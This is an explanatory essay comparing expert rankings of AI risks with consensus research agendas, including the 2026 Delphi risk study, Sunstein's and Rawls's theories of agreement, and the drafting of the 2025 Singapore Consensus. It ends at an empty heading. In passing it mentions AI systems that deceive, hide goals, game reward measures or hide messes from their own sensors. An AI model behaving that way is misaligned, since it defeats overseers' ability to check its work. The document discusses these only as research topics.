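# Expert Consensus on AI Safety Research Priorities as an Alternative to Ranking AI Risks

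## What is the difference between ranking AI risks and agreeing on research priorities?

Expert consensus on AI safety research priorities is agreement among AI researchers about which problems deserve work, reached without first settling which of AI's dangers is the worst. Its best-known product is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which a large, mixed group of experts issued in May 2025 and revised in July 2026. The more familiar way to set priorities is for experts to list the dangers, judge how bad each one is, and recommend sending money and attention to the worst. Judging severity is difficult with AI because well-informed people's estimates of the same danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

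A risk ranking orders possible harms from AI by how likely, severe or worrying experts judge them to be. A research agenda lists problems that its compilers think are worth working on, and it need not put them in any order. For example, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lays out research directions for people who already worry that AI could destroy humanity, but it explicitly does not argue for prioritizing some over others. Strictly speaking, a research priority is a problem that deserves resources ahead of others, but many documents also call any item on an unordered list a priority. The distinction matters most when there isn't enough money to fund every item, because funders then need to know which sense the signatories meant.

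How someone ranks AI harms does not by itself determine what research they would fund, which also depends on tractability (how much progress a given amount of money and time would produce) and on how much work others are already doing. Suppose a government asks two researchers which harm from general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do a wide range of tasks, is worst. The first says a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The second says hiring software, built on the same kind of model, that turns down qualified applicants from minority groups year after year. Both may still ask for better evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, because neither can demonstrate the feared behaviour without them. A third researcher may share the first one's fear of biological weapons but think evaluations are a poor use of money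 and want vaccine research instead.

### The two communities

Much of the argument over ranking AI risks is between two groups of researchers. The AI safety community concentrates on misuse, misaligned behaviour (systems acting against the goals of their designers or users) and loss of control in increasingly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its origins to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines far more capable than people could threaten human survival. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward measure and how people can supervise work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing human extinction as a leading moral cause, has strongly influenced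 the field. But safety research also extends beyond extinction risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found a wide range of safety research on practical problems in current systems, such as inputs that attackers design to make a model fail.

The AI ethics community concentrates on bias, fairness, accountability and harms from systems already in use. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system fails, a safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to see a system that has absorbed society's inequalities and now applies them on a larger scale. Ethics researchers therefore put more weight on regulation, legal responsibility and giving affected people a say in design. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, the safety community treats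 the alignment of AI with human values as a problem of control, and the ethics community treats it as a problem of justice.

These labels are rough, and many people fit both. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses them for convenience and notes that some people count alignment research as a third camp. It also warns against attributing the whole divide to money and professional rivalry, though both contribute. The disagreement has three other distinct sources: forecasts, standards of evidence, and values.

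### Forecasts, evidence and values

The largest gaps appear in forecasts. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups moved only a little closer after months of structured discussion.

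Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the roots of such gaps in transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests from technology. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, paired optimists with pessimists on the same risk, and identified the premises on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts and only 11.1% values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safeguards to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. Long-range forecasts are based on causal beliefs of this sort, so it seems fair to treat the two together.

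People can also disagree about what evidence justifies making a forecast at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes written comments from its expert panel that show this disagreement. One expert was most worried about biased decisions in courts and hospitals, AI-driven fraud and misinformation, because these harms are "unfolding right now" and depend on no speculative breakthrough. Another extrapolated from trends in test results that by 2030 the best models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned system to mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody can yet check claims based on this kind of extrapolation, but insisting on evidence of current harm would mean waiting until an unprecedented harm had happened.

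Recorded harms are also hard to measure. A third panellist described formulas for estimating kidney function that overestimate it in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. It is unclear whether to count all of those deaths or only those that the most plausible alternative test would have prevented. The panellist pointed out that this alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

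Values enter when people must decide whose harm comes first. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among critics of AI safety: attention to improbable extinction scenarios draws money and talent away from harms that already fall on marginalized groups, whose claims then wait until someone has dealt with a speculative future. Someone could accept every probability a safety researcher offers and still make this argument. (The complaint from the other side is mostly about tractability. Engineers object that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too unspecific to build into a model.)

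The 11.1% figure for values probably understates their part in the dispute over ranking. The podcast's guests do not represent the two communities well. More importantly, Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagreed about the size of one risk, so they did not compare people who fear extinction with people who fear discrimination. Values were more prominent in the debate about AI companionship, although that debate supplied few arguments and the difference was not statistically significant. In it, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the reductions in loneliness that the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda reported from conversational AI. He questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question, which further measurement of loneliness would not have resolved.

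### What a ranking yields: the 2026 Delphi study

The study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to rank AI's risks by expert judgement. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for the study, mentions staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers and risk managers from banks and other large companies.

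The experts considered 24 risks, which range from toxic content and unequal performance across groups to misaligned systems and the welfare of AI itself. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Each expert rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

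These were the five highest-rated risks under business as usual:

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to deceive, design weapons, attack computer systems or spread itself | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | Races between developers or states that lead to the release of unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
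| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make or use weapons, including malware | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | AI inadvertently producing or spreading falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The top five risks are only 0.05 of a point apart, and their intervals for catastrophe overlap, so their order deserves little weight. The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics ties for the highest mean severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe.

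The ranking also depends on the scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, while the chance from environmental harm is 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralization also stay above 10%. A government that expects sensible countermeasures would therefore work from a different ranking than one that expects none. Experts may also have pictured quite different countermeasures, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigation scenario brief.

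The most noticed result was that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. That is a high level of alarm, but the study's definition of catastrophe falls far short of extinction. Some panellists thought the world had already crossed the financial threshold, and one argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. Another pointed out that a year's unemployment for a million well-paid programmers would qualify, even in a future that turned out well for almost everyone. Readers also cannot add the 18 figures together, because the catastrophes would probably be correlated, and the study did not estimate the chance that at least one occurs. The 10% line is only a convenient marker, and a small change in the definitions could move a risk across it.

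Putting 24 risks on a single scale also requires deciding how unlike harms compare. Saeri and colleagues placed a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and global democratic collapse on the same level, and they acknowledge that these may not be equivalent. Irreversible authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead. Surveying experts about AI cannot settle how these harms compare, because that is a question about values, but researchers must choose an answer before the survey begins.

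### Experts' top concerns

The most telling result for the argument over priorities is how widely experts differed on which risks concerned them most. The researchers showed all 272 experts the same 24 risks and asked them to pick their top three concerns for the next five years. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so there was some agreement.

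The order of concern did not match the order of severity either. Overreliance, which means people trusting or depending on AI systems too much, ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Experts may worry more about risks outside their own field because those risks are in the news, or they may care about things the severity scale does not measure.

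Some of the written comments support the second explanation. One expert passed over highly probable risks that safeguards would probably contain, and chose overreliance because it grows quietly and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions have built on it. Another chose the loss of human agency, expecting it to be neglected over the next five years, when the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might arise. Two comments cannot explain how 272 people answered, but they suggest that "what concerns you most?" is an ambiguous question. Both experts were already weighing neglect and preventability, which matter a lot for deciding where effort should go but have little to do with how bad a harm would be.

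### How far the figures can be trusted

Unlike the list of concerns, the severity ranking has the weakness of comparing ratings from overlapping but different groups of experts. Experts rated severity only for risks within their self-declared expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and an expert who rated one of these may not have rated the other. If specialists in one subject are more pessimistic than specialists in another, their subject will rank higher, and readers could not detect this from the averages.

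The figures are also averages of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and earlier forecasting research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Averages can hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues set a formal threshold for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on how severe it is. They report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, even after three rounds of reading one another's reasons.

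The study does not show whether the split is between the safety and ethics communities. The researchers recorded each expert's region, type of employer, gender and areas of expertise, but neither the paper nor its supplements compare the ratings of experts from different disciplines. The data are public, so someone could still compare ratings by area of expertise.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) allows a rougher comparison. It surveyed 111 AI experts and reported results separately for safety researchers, academics and people in industry. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated scored 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The claim that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks scored 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71 in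 the same groups. All three groups therefore leaned towards agreement on what researchers should attend to, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was one point, half the gap on how large the danger is.

This is weak evidence. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. The survey also had no separate category for ethics researchers, and respondents could agree that colleagues should be concerned about something without giving anything up.

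The Delphi study did not cover which countermeasures work or how tractable each risk is, and a larger or better-balanced panel would not fill that gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response than a moderate one that is easy to fix. A funder who accepted every number in their table would still not know which research to pay for. One way to find out is to have experts rate research areas directly, as *Expert Survey* (2025) did. The less demanding proposal behind the Singapore Consensus is to ask experts with different fears which research they would all like to see done, record what they agree on, and leave the ranking of the risks open.

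## How can experts who rank the risks differently agree on what to study?

Experts who disagree about AI's dangers can still agree on research if they want the same work for different reasons, if competitors can share the work without giving much away, or if the work reduces several harms at once. An expert's signature on a list of priorities does not show which of these conditions led to it, and the conditions fail in different circumstances.

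### Agreement without a shared theory

The idea that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why has a long history in law. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized" and defended them in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges have to decide the case in front of them even when they hold different theories of law. In Sunstein's account, they agree on the result and a narrow explanation for it, and offer nothing more abstract than the case requires. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

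Suppose a city fires a clerk for criticizing the mayor in a letter to a newspaper. One judge values free speech because it helps voters assess officials, and another because people have a right to speak their minds. Both can rule that the city may not fire a clerk for a letter that did not disrupt the clerk's work, even though they would probably disagree on a general theory of free speech.

Sunstein's Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, begin with a passage in which John Stuart Mill observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends". They end by suggesting that incompletely theorized agreements play a large part outside the courts too, in democratic discussion and many other areas of social life.

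Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished two kinds of agreement. People who write a constitution may agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it forbids, while people who live under one may agree on particular doctrines and practices but disagree about the principle behind them. Research agendas can contain both kinds. "Make AI trustworthy" resembles the first, because nearly everyone can sign it even though they may want quite different work. "Find out how often test questions also appear in training data" is closer to the second, because it is a specific task that people can support for different reasons.

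The philosopher John Rawls used a related idea, the overlapping consensus, to explain how a democracy can hold together when its citizens have different religions and moral outlooks. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) argues that these citizens may still agree on one political conception of justice, which each supports from within their own outlook. They therefore share a principle, whereas Sunstein's judges share only a ruling and may reject one another's principles altogether. An overlapping consensus about AI might be that developers must show a system is safe before they release it. A safety researcher could support this principle because of the danger of losing control, and an ethics researcher because of the rights of the people affected. An incompletely theorized agreement might only be to pay for a particular set of tests.

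Rawls cared about this difference because he wanted agreement to last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that an arrangement based only on the interests of individuals or groups is a modus vivendi, a truce "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". When circumstances change, the parties may no longer have a reason to keep to it. But Rawls wanted stability across generations. A research agenda that its compilers revise every year or so needs much less stability, so the lack of a shared principle is a smaller defect in an agenda than in a constitution.

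### Near-term and long-term concerns about AI

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to the split between AI researchers who focus on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. This split largely matches the one between the AI ethics and AI safety communities.

Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when two conditions hold. First, the underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to work through it. Second, both sides must want to address the same urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas acknowledge that applying the idea to AI assumes both conditions are met, which others might dispute.

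Stix and Maas argue for cooperation mainly because it protects experts' influence. Policymakers who hear experts quarrel may start to treat them as competing interest groups. They give three historical examples. In nanotechnology, a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley came to caricature the field, and researchers missed a chance to engage politicians on responsible development. By contrast, biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems also maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

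Three chosen cases suggest that united experts can influence policy, but they cannot establish that unity caused the successes. They are also weak evidence for Sunstein's kind of agreement, in which experts agree on a conclusion but reject each other's reasons for it. The scientists at Asilomar shared a worry about biohazards, and the opponents of missile defence shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked.

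Stix and Maas suggest four areas of policy where such an agreement might form:

- **Publication of research open to misuse.** Some people fear that criminals and propagandists will exploit new models now, and others fear the open development of far more advanced systems later.
- **Military uses of AI.** Activists and lawyers with near-term and long-term concerns had already worked together on international regulation.
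- **Public discourse.** AI-generated disinformation harms current debate and could also leave a society less able to make good decisions about later dangers.
- **Personal autonomy.** Opaque systems that steer people's behaviour trouble critics of commercial surveillance. They also trouble people who fear that one generation could use technology to fix its values in place indefinitely.

Their definition of AI policy includes the research agendas behind it, and some of their most specific suggestions are research questions. For example, do companies correct a biased or unsafe product after someone publicly names the problem? Do codes of ethics change the decisions programmers make at work? When do international institutions for governing AI become vulnerable to capture by the industry they regulate? Someone could want answers to all of these without a view on whether AI threatens human survival.

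They also concede that such an agreement has limits. It may be brittle, because the parties have not examined their differences and may not know which future question will break it. It is also a stopgap. By settling quickly on policy X, the two sides might cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Critics who say that agreeing on research merely delays the argument about risk have a similar worry. This problem seems smaller for research than for law, because a funder with enough money can pay for both X and Y while the conversation continues.

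Stix and Maas's last concern applies to research as much as to law. A carelessly worded agreement may contain a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" instead of a certification scheme with specified tests. People would then have no concrete policy and less reason to discuss their differences openly. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario".

### Research that competitors can share

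Competing companies and governments also risk helping a rival when they share research, even if they all want it done. The Singapore documents use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research or information that competitors gain from sharing because it gives rivals little advantage.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from a lower chance of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

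Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this example and look for comparable work in AI. They considered four areas of technical AI safety and asked four questions about each. Would cooperation advance potentially harmful AI capabilities worldwide? Would it help a rival improve relative to its partner? Would it expose sensitive information about other technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure? And would it give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software? Their answers were as follows:

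| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

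Verification means confirming a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It does little to improve AI systems, although inspectors who visit a data centre might learn about its security. A partner could also build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues propose countering this by developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computing clusters, which people could divert to other purposes.

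Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. They do not advise against the other two, and no rating in the table is higher than moderate. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. That missing comparison matters most for protocols, which received the lowest rating on every question. They did so because writing them means recording what everyone already knows, so cooperation on protocols may also produce little new research.

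How easily rivals can cooperate on evaluations depends on what they are testing. They can jointly test for false or biased content without revealing much to each other. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help build a biological weapon may require specialist knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. The techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance can also be useful to developers. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in.

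The easiest evaluations to share are therefore often about harms that the ethics community emphasizes. Some of the hardest to share are about weapons and cyberattacks, the most common top concern in the 2026 Delphi study. Looking for areas of mutual interest finds research that is easy to share, but it leaves out some of the most important work.

This kind of agreement is also close to what Rawls called a modus vivendi, which lasts only while it serves each party's interests. If one country takes a large lead in the hardware that verification relies on, it may no longer want to cooperate on verification, even if nobody has changed their mind about the dangers of AI. Individual scientists are less constrained by these calculations than governments. In the data that Bucknall and colleagues used, China became the leading foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017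 and remained so, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

### Research that reduces several harms

Some research is useful against several harms because reducing each of them requires the same missing knowledge. The clearest case is the science of evaluation, which studies how to make tests of AI systems reliable. If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model's score will be misleading, whether the test measures biased hiring decisions or skill at hacking. A better way to detect this problem would help researchers who worry about either. Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could share this foundational work more safely than tests of particular dangerous abilities, because it is less likely to reveal sensitive information about current systems.

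Experts who rank the risks differently could also agree to study incident reporting. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss cases that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. A good reporting system could then record both a discriminatory decision about benefits and an AI agent that broke into a computer.

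Roytburg and Miller find similar overlaps in the two communities' existing technical work. Ethics researchers study transparency, and safety researchers study interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Both groups are responding to the same problem, that nobody fully understands how these models reach their outputs. Roytburg and Miller also pair accountability with scalable oversight, the safety community's term for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex or extensive for people to check directly.

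Experts who agree on a topic may still need different research on it. Someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation they can understand and challenge. A safety researcher may want to know whether a model is concealing a goal, which could require a detailed study of its internal computations. A tool that does one of these jobs well might be useless for the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes the emerging field of sociotechnical safety, which brings social science into AI safety, as a largely open space for investigating where the communities overlap. For now, funders would have to check whether each project that sounds useful to both communities actually is.

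### A worked example

An invented example shows how far such research can take two people who rank harms differently. The numbers are only an illustration. Expert A gives discrimination a weight of 0.8 and loss of control a weight of 0.2, and expert B does the reverse. Each calculates a project's value by multiplying the weight of each harm by the amount the project reduces it, and adding the results:

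value = (weight of discrimination × reduction in discrimination) + (weight of loss of control × reduction in loss of control)

There are three projects that cost the same. Bias auditing checks systems for discrimination. Containment develops ways to keep a system within limits that it cannot override. Evaluation science improves the tests for both discrimination and systems exceeding their limits.

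| Project | Reduction in discrimination | Reduction in loss of control | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias auditing | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Containment | 0 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Evaluation science | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both experts would sign a statement recommending evaluation science. But if each had money for only one project, A would fund bias auditing and B would fund containment. Both would fund evaluation science second, so their agreement affects what they fund only when the budget is large enough for two projects.

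If evaluation science instead reduces each harm by 0.6, both experts value it at 0.60, more than the 0.56 they give their specialized favourites, so both put it first. But an expert who gave discrimination a weight of 0.9 would still prefer bias auditing, valuing it at 0.63. With these numbers, evaluation science comes first only for people whose weight on discrimination is between about 0.14 and 0.86.

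A and B might also choose evaluation science at its original value if they had to share one budget. Suppose they would otherwise toss a coin between bias auditing and containment. Each would then have an even chance of getting a project worth 0.56 or one worth 0.14, for an average of 0.35. Evaluation science is worth 0.50 to each of them, so both do better by agreeing on it. A committee can therefore have good reason to recommend work that none of its members would have chosen alone.

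The example assumes that A and B agree about what each project would achieve. Many real disagreements about AI are about what causes what, and these can remove the overlap completely. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety techniques also make models more capable. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Suppose B believes that evaluation science would have a similar side effect, increasing the danger of losing control by 0.2. Its value to B is then (0.2 × 0.5) − (0.8 × 0.2), or −0.06. B would now oppose the project, even though B's view of how much each harm matters has not changed.

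### Lists by overlap and lists by inclusion

A and B could write a joint list of research priorities in two ways. A list by overlap contains only the projects that everyone values, while a list by inclusion contains every project that anyone values. If valuing a project means scoring it at least 0.4, the overlap list contains only evaluation science, and the inclusion list contains all three projects. If any score above zero were enough, the two lists would be identical, because A sees a little value in containment and B sees a little in bias auditing.

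A list by overlap is evidence that every signatory considers every item worth doing, but not that anyone would rank a particular item first or fund it at the expense of something else. A list by inclusion is weaker evidence of agreement, because an item needs only one supporter, as long as the other signatories don't object strongly enough to withhold their names. Two people who agreed on nothing could produce such a list by combining their separate ones. It could still help a student choose a topic or a funder find gaps, and it may show that each group accepts the other's problems as legitimate subjects of research.

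It can be hard to tell from a published document whether its compilers worked by overlap or by inclusion, but the length of the list is one clue. As more kinds of expert join, a list made by overlap tends to get shorter, while one made by inclusion tends to get longer. A long list from a very mixed group therefore probably has many items that were added by inclusion.

Broad headings make it harder to tell whether experts agree on what to study. Experts A and B might both endorse "evaluation" when A means tests for discrimination and B means tests for loss of control. They would agree on the heading, but the projects under it would include some that only A supports and others that only B supports. The most direct way to check for agreement is to ask each signatory about each project separately.

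### Is this kind of agreement too shallow?

Critics can reasonably object that such agreements are shallow, because people sign when the document leaves out whatever divides them, then disagree again as soon as someone has to choose. Stix and Maas report that critics have made a similar objection to the many codes of AI ethics, which converge somewhat on paper but hide disagreements about what their principles mean and require in practice.

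*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* also warns of "false consensus", because some disagreements between the communities reflect legitimate differences in values, which a healthy field should preserve. It therefore recommends a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts over values. In the worked example, A and B could investigate whether evaluation science reduces loss of control by 0.5, but they could not determine by experiment whether discrimination deserves a weight of 0.8 or 0.2. A joint statement that blurred the two questions could give the impression that they had settled both.

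Sunstein argues that people can act together without sharing a theory. Agreement on particulars contributes to social stability and lets people with different convictions show one another respect. An ethics researcher can help build a better test without conceding that human extinction is likely, and a safety researcher can use it without accepting a particular theory of justice. If they had to agree on these questions first, they might never build the test.

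Sunstein's argument is a good defence of cooperation between people with different reasons, but he designed it for courts, where a ruling decides who wins the case whatever each judge's reasons were. A list of research priorities usually commits its signatories to nothing, and A gives up very little by letting B add another item. The argument therefore fits A and B much better when they jointly pay for evaluation science than when they both sign a statement that evaluation is important.

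Stix and Maas recommend keeping such agreements tied to concrete, actionable goals. For a research agenda, this would mean naming projects and how much money each should get. The signatories would then have to consider what they were willing to give up. If A spent money on evaluation science that could have gone to bias auditing, that would be much stronger evidence of agreement than A's signature.

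## How was the 2025 Singapore Consensus made, and what did it agree on?

Eight researchers drafted the Singapore Consensus, more than 100 people discussed it at a one-day meeting, and there is no record of a vote on it. The document contains no budgets and does not rank its research problems, so its contributors gave up very little by agreeing to it. Its organizers had earlier examples to follow, because researchers had been writing shared agendas for AI safety for ten years.

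### Earlier agendas

In January 2015 more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Cambridge research centre CSER, lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, DeepMind's three co-founders and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds such research, hosts the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which now shows 11,251 signatures. Signing committed people to little, since the letter's central claim, reprinted in *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), is that this research is important and timely and that some of it can start now.

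The letter was based on *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote with help from people at a 2015 conference. They warned that its examples of research topics were not a complete list. The examples include forecasting which jobs machines will take over, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, working out whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and keeping control of systems that outperform people at most mental work.

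Russell and his co-authors argued that the chance of such systems only had to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They also cited a panel that the AI society AAAI convened in 2008–09. Its members were generally sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively, but they still saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. This is an early case of experts agreeing on research into a danger that most of them doubted. The insurance argument supports spending some money but doesn't show how to divide it.

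*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has a much narrower subject. It describes five problems that could cause accidents in machine learning and illustrates each with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or cover a mess so that it no longer detects one. It might throw away something valuable because asking about every object takes too long, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while learning. It might also fail on a factory floor after training in an office. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but left it out. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them often led to imprecise speculation.

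The Singapore Consensus also leaves out policy research, but it still includes research on superintelligence. Russell and Max Tegmark, who wrote the 2015 priorities with a third co-author, were on its planning committee, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was a contributor.

The most direct predecessor was the International AI Safety Report, published in early 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chaired it, and 33 governments backed it. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. Policymakers can read the Consensus alongside the Report to see what researchers still want to find out.

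### From draft to publication

The Singapore government held its first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) in December 2023. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, says the meeting produced 12 questions about AI's future, many on governance and safety. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, then organized a second meeting, which covered only safety. SCAI's stated aim is to bring experts together to "collectively articulate and set priorities".

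An Expert Planning Committee of eight produced a consultation draft. Its members, all with academic affiliations, were Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute MILA, Dawn Song and Russell of UC Berkeley, Tegmark of MIT, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) draws on the International AI Safety Report and other recent research frameworks, 13 of which it names. Three set out the thinking of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two came from government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The rest include a survey of alignment research, a catalogue of AI risks and a 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models.

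The outline seems to have been in place before the meeting. The programme, last updated on 24 April, two days before the meeting (SCAI, 2025), has one session for each of the three areas in the finished document. Participants could still change what went into each area, but people who receive a structured draft usually comment on it instead of proposing a different one. The committee therefore probably had more influence than the phrase "more than 100 experts" suggests.

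The meeting took place on 26 April 2025, in the same week as ICLR, a machine learning conference that had brought about 8,500 people to Singapore. SCAI (2025) lists 111 participants, and Song and colleagues report that they came from 11 countries. The participants included people from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Chinese universities and laboratories, and from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea.

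Bengio opened with a talk on the International AI Safety Report. The programme then set aside four hours for the three sessions, one for discussion in smaller groups, and one for takeaways and closing remarks. If the 111 participants had shared the five hours of sessions and group discussion equally, each would have had less than three minutes to speak, so much of the detailed work probably happened in writing.

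The text went through several rounds of changes in response to written and spoken comments. The organizers published it on 8 May, 12 days after the 26 April meeting. Song and colleagues do not say when each round took place, and some may have come before the meeting. Even so, the process was quick compared with the 2026 Delphi study, whose three rounds took three months.

### What being a contributor meant

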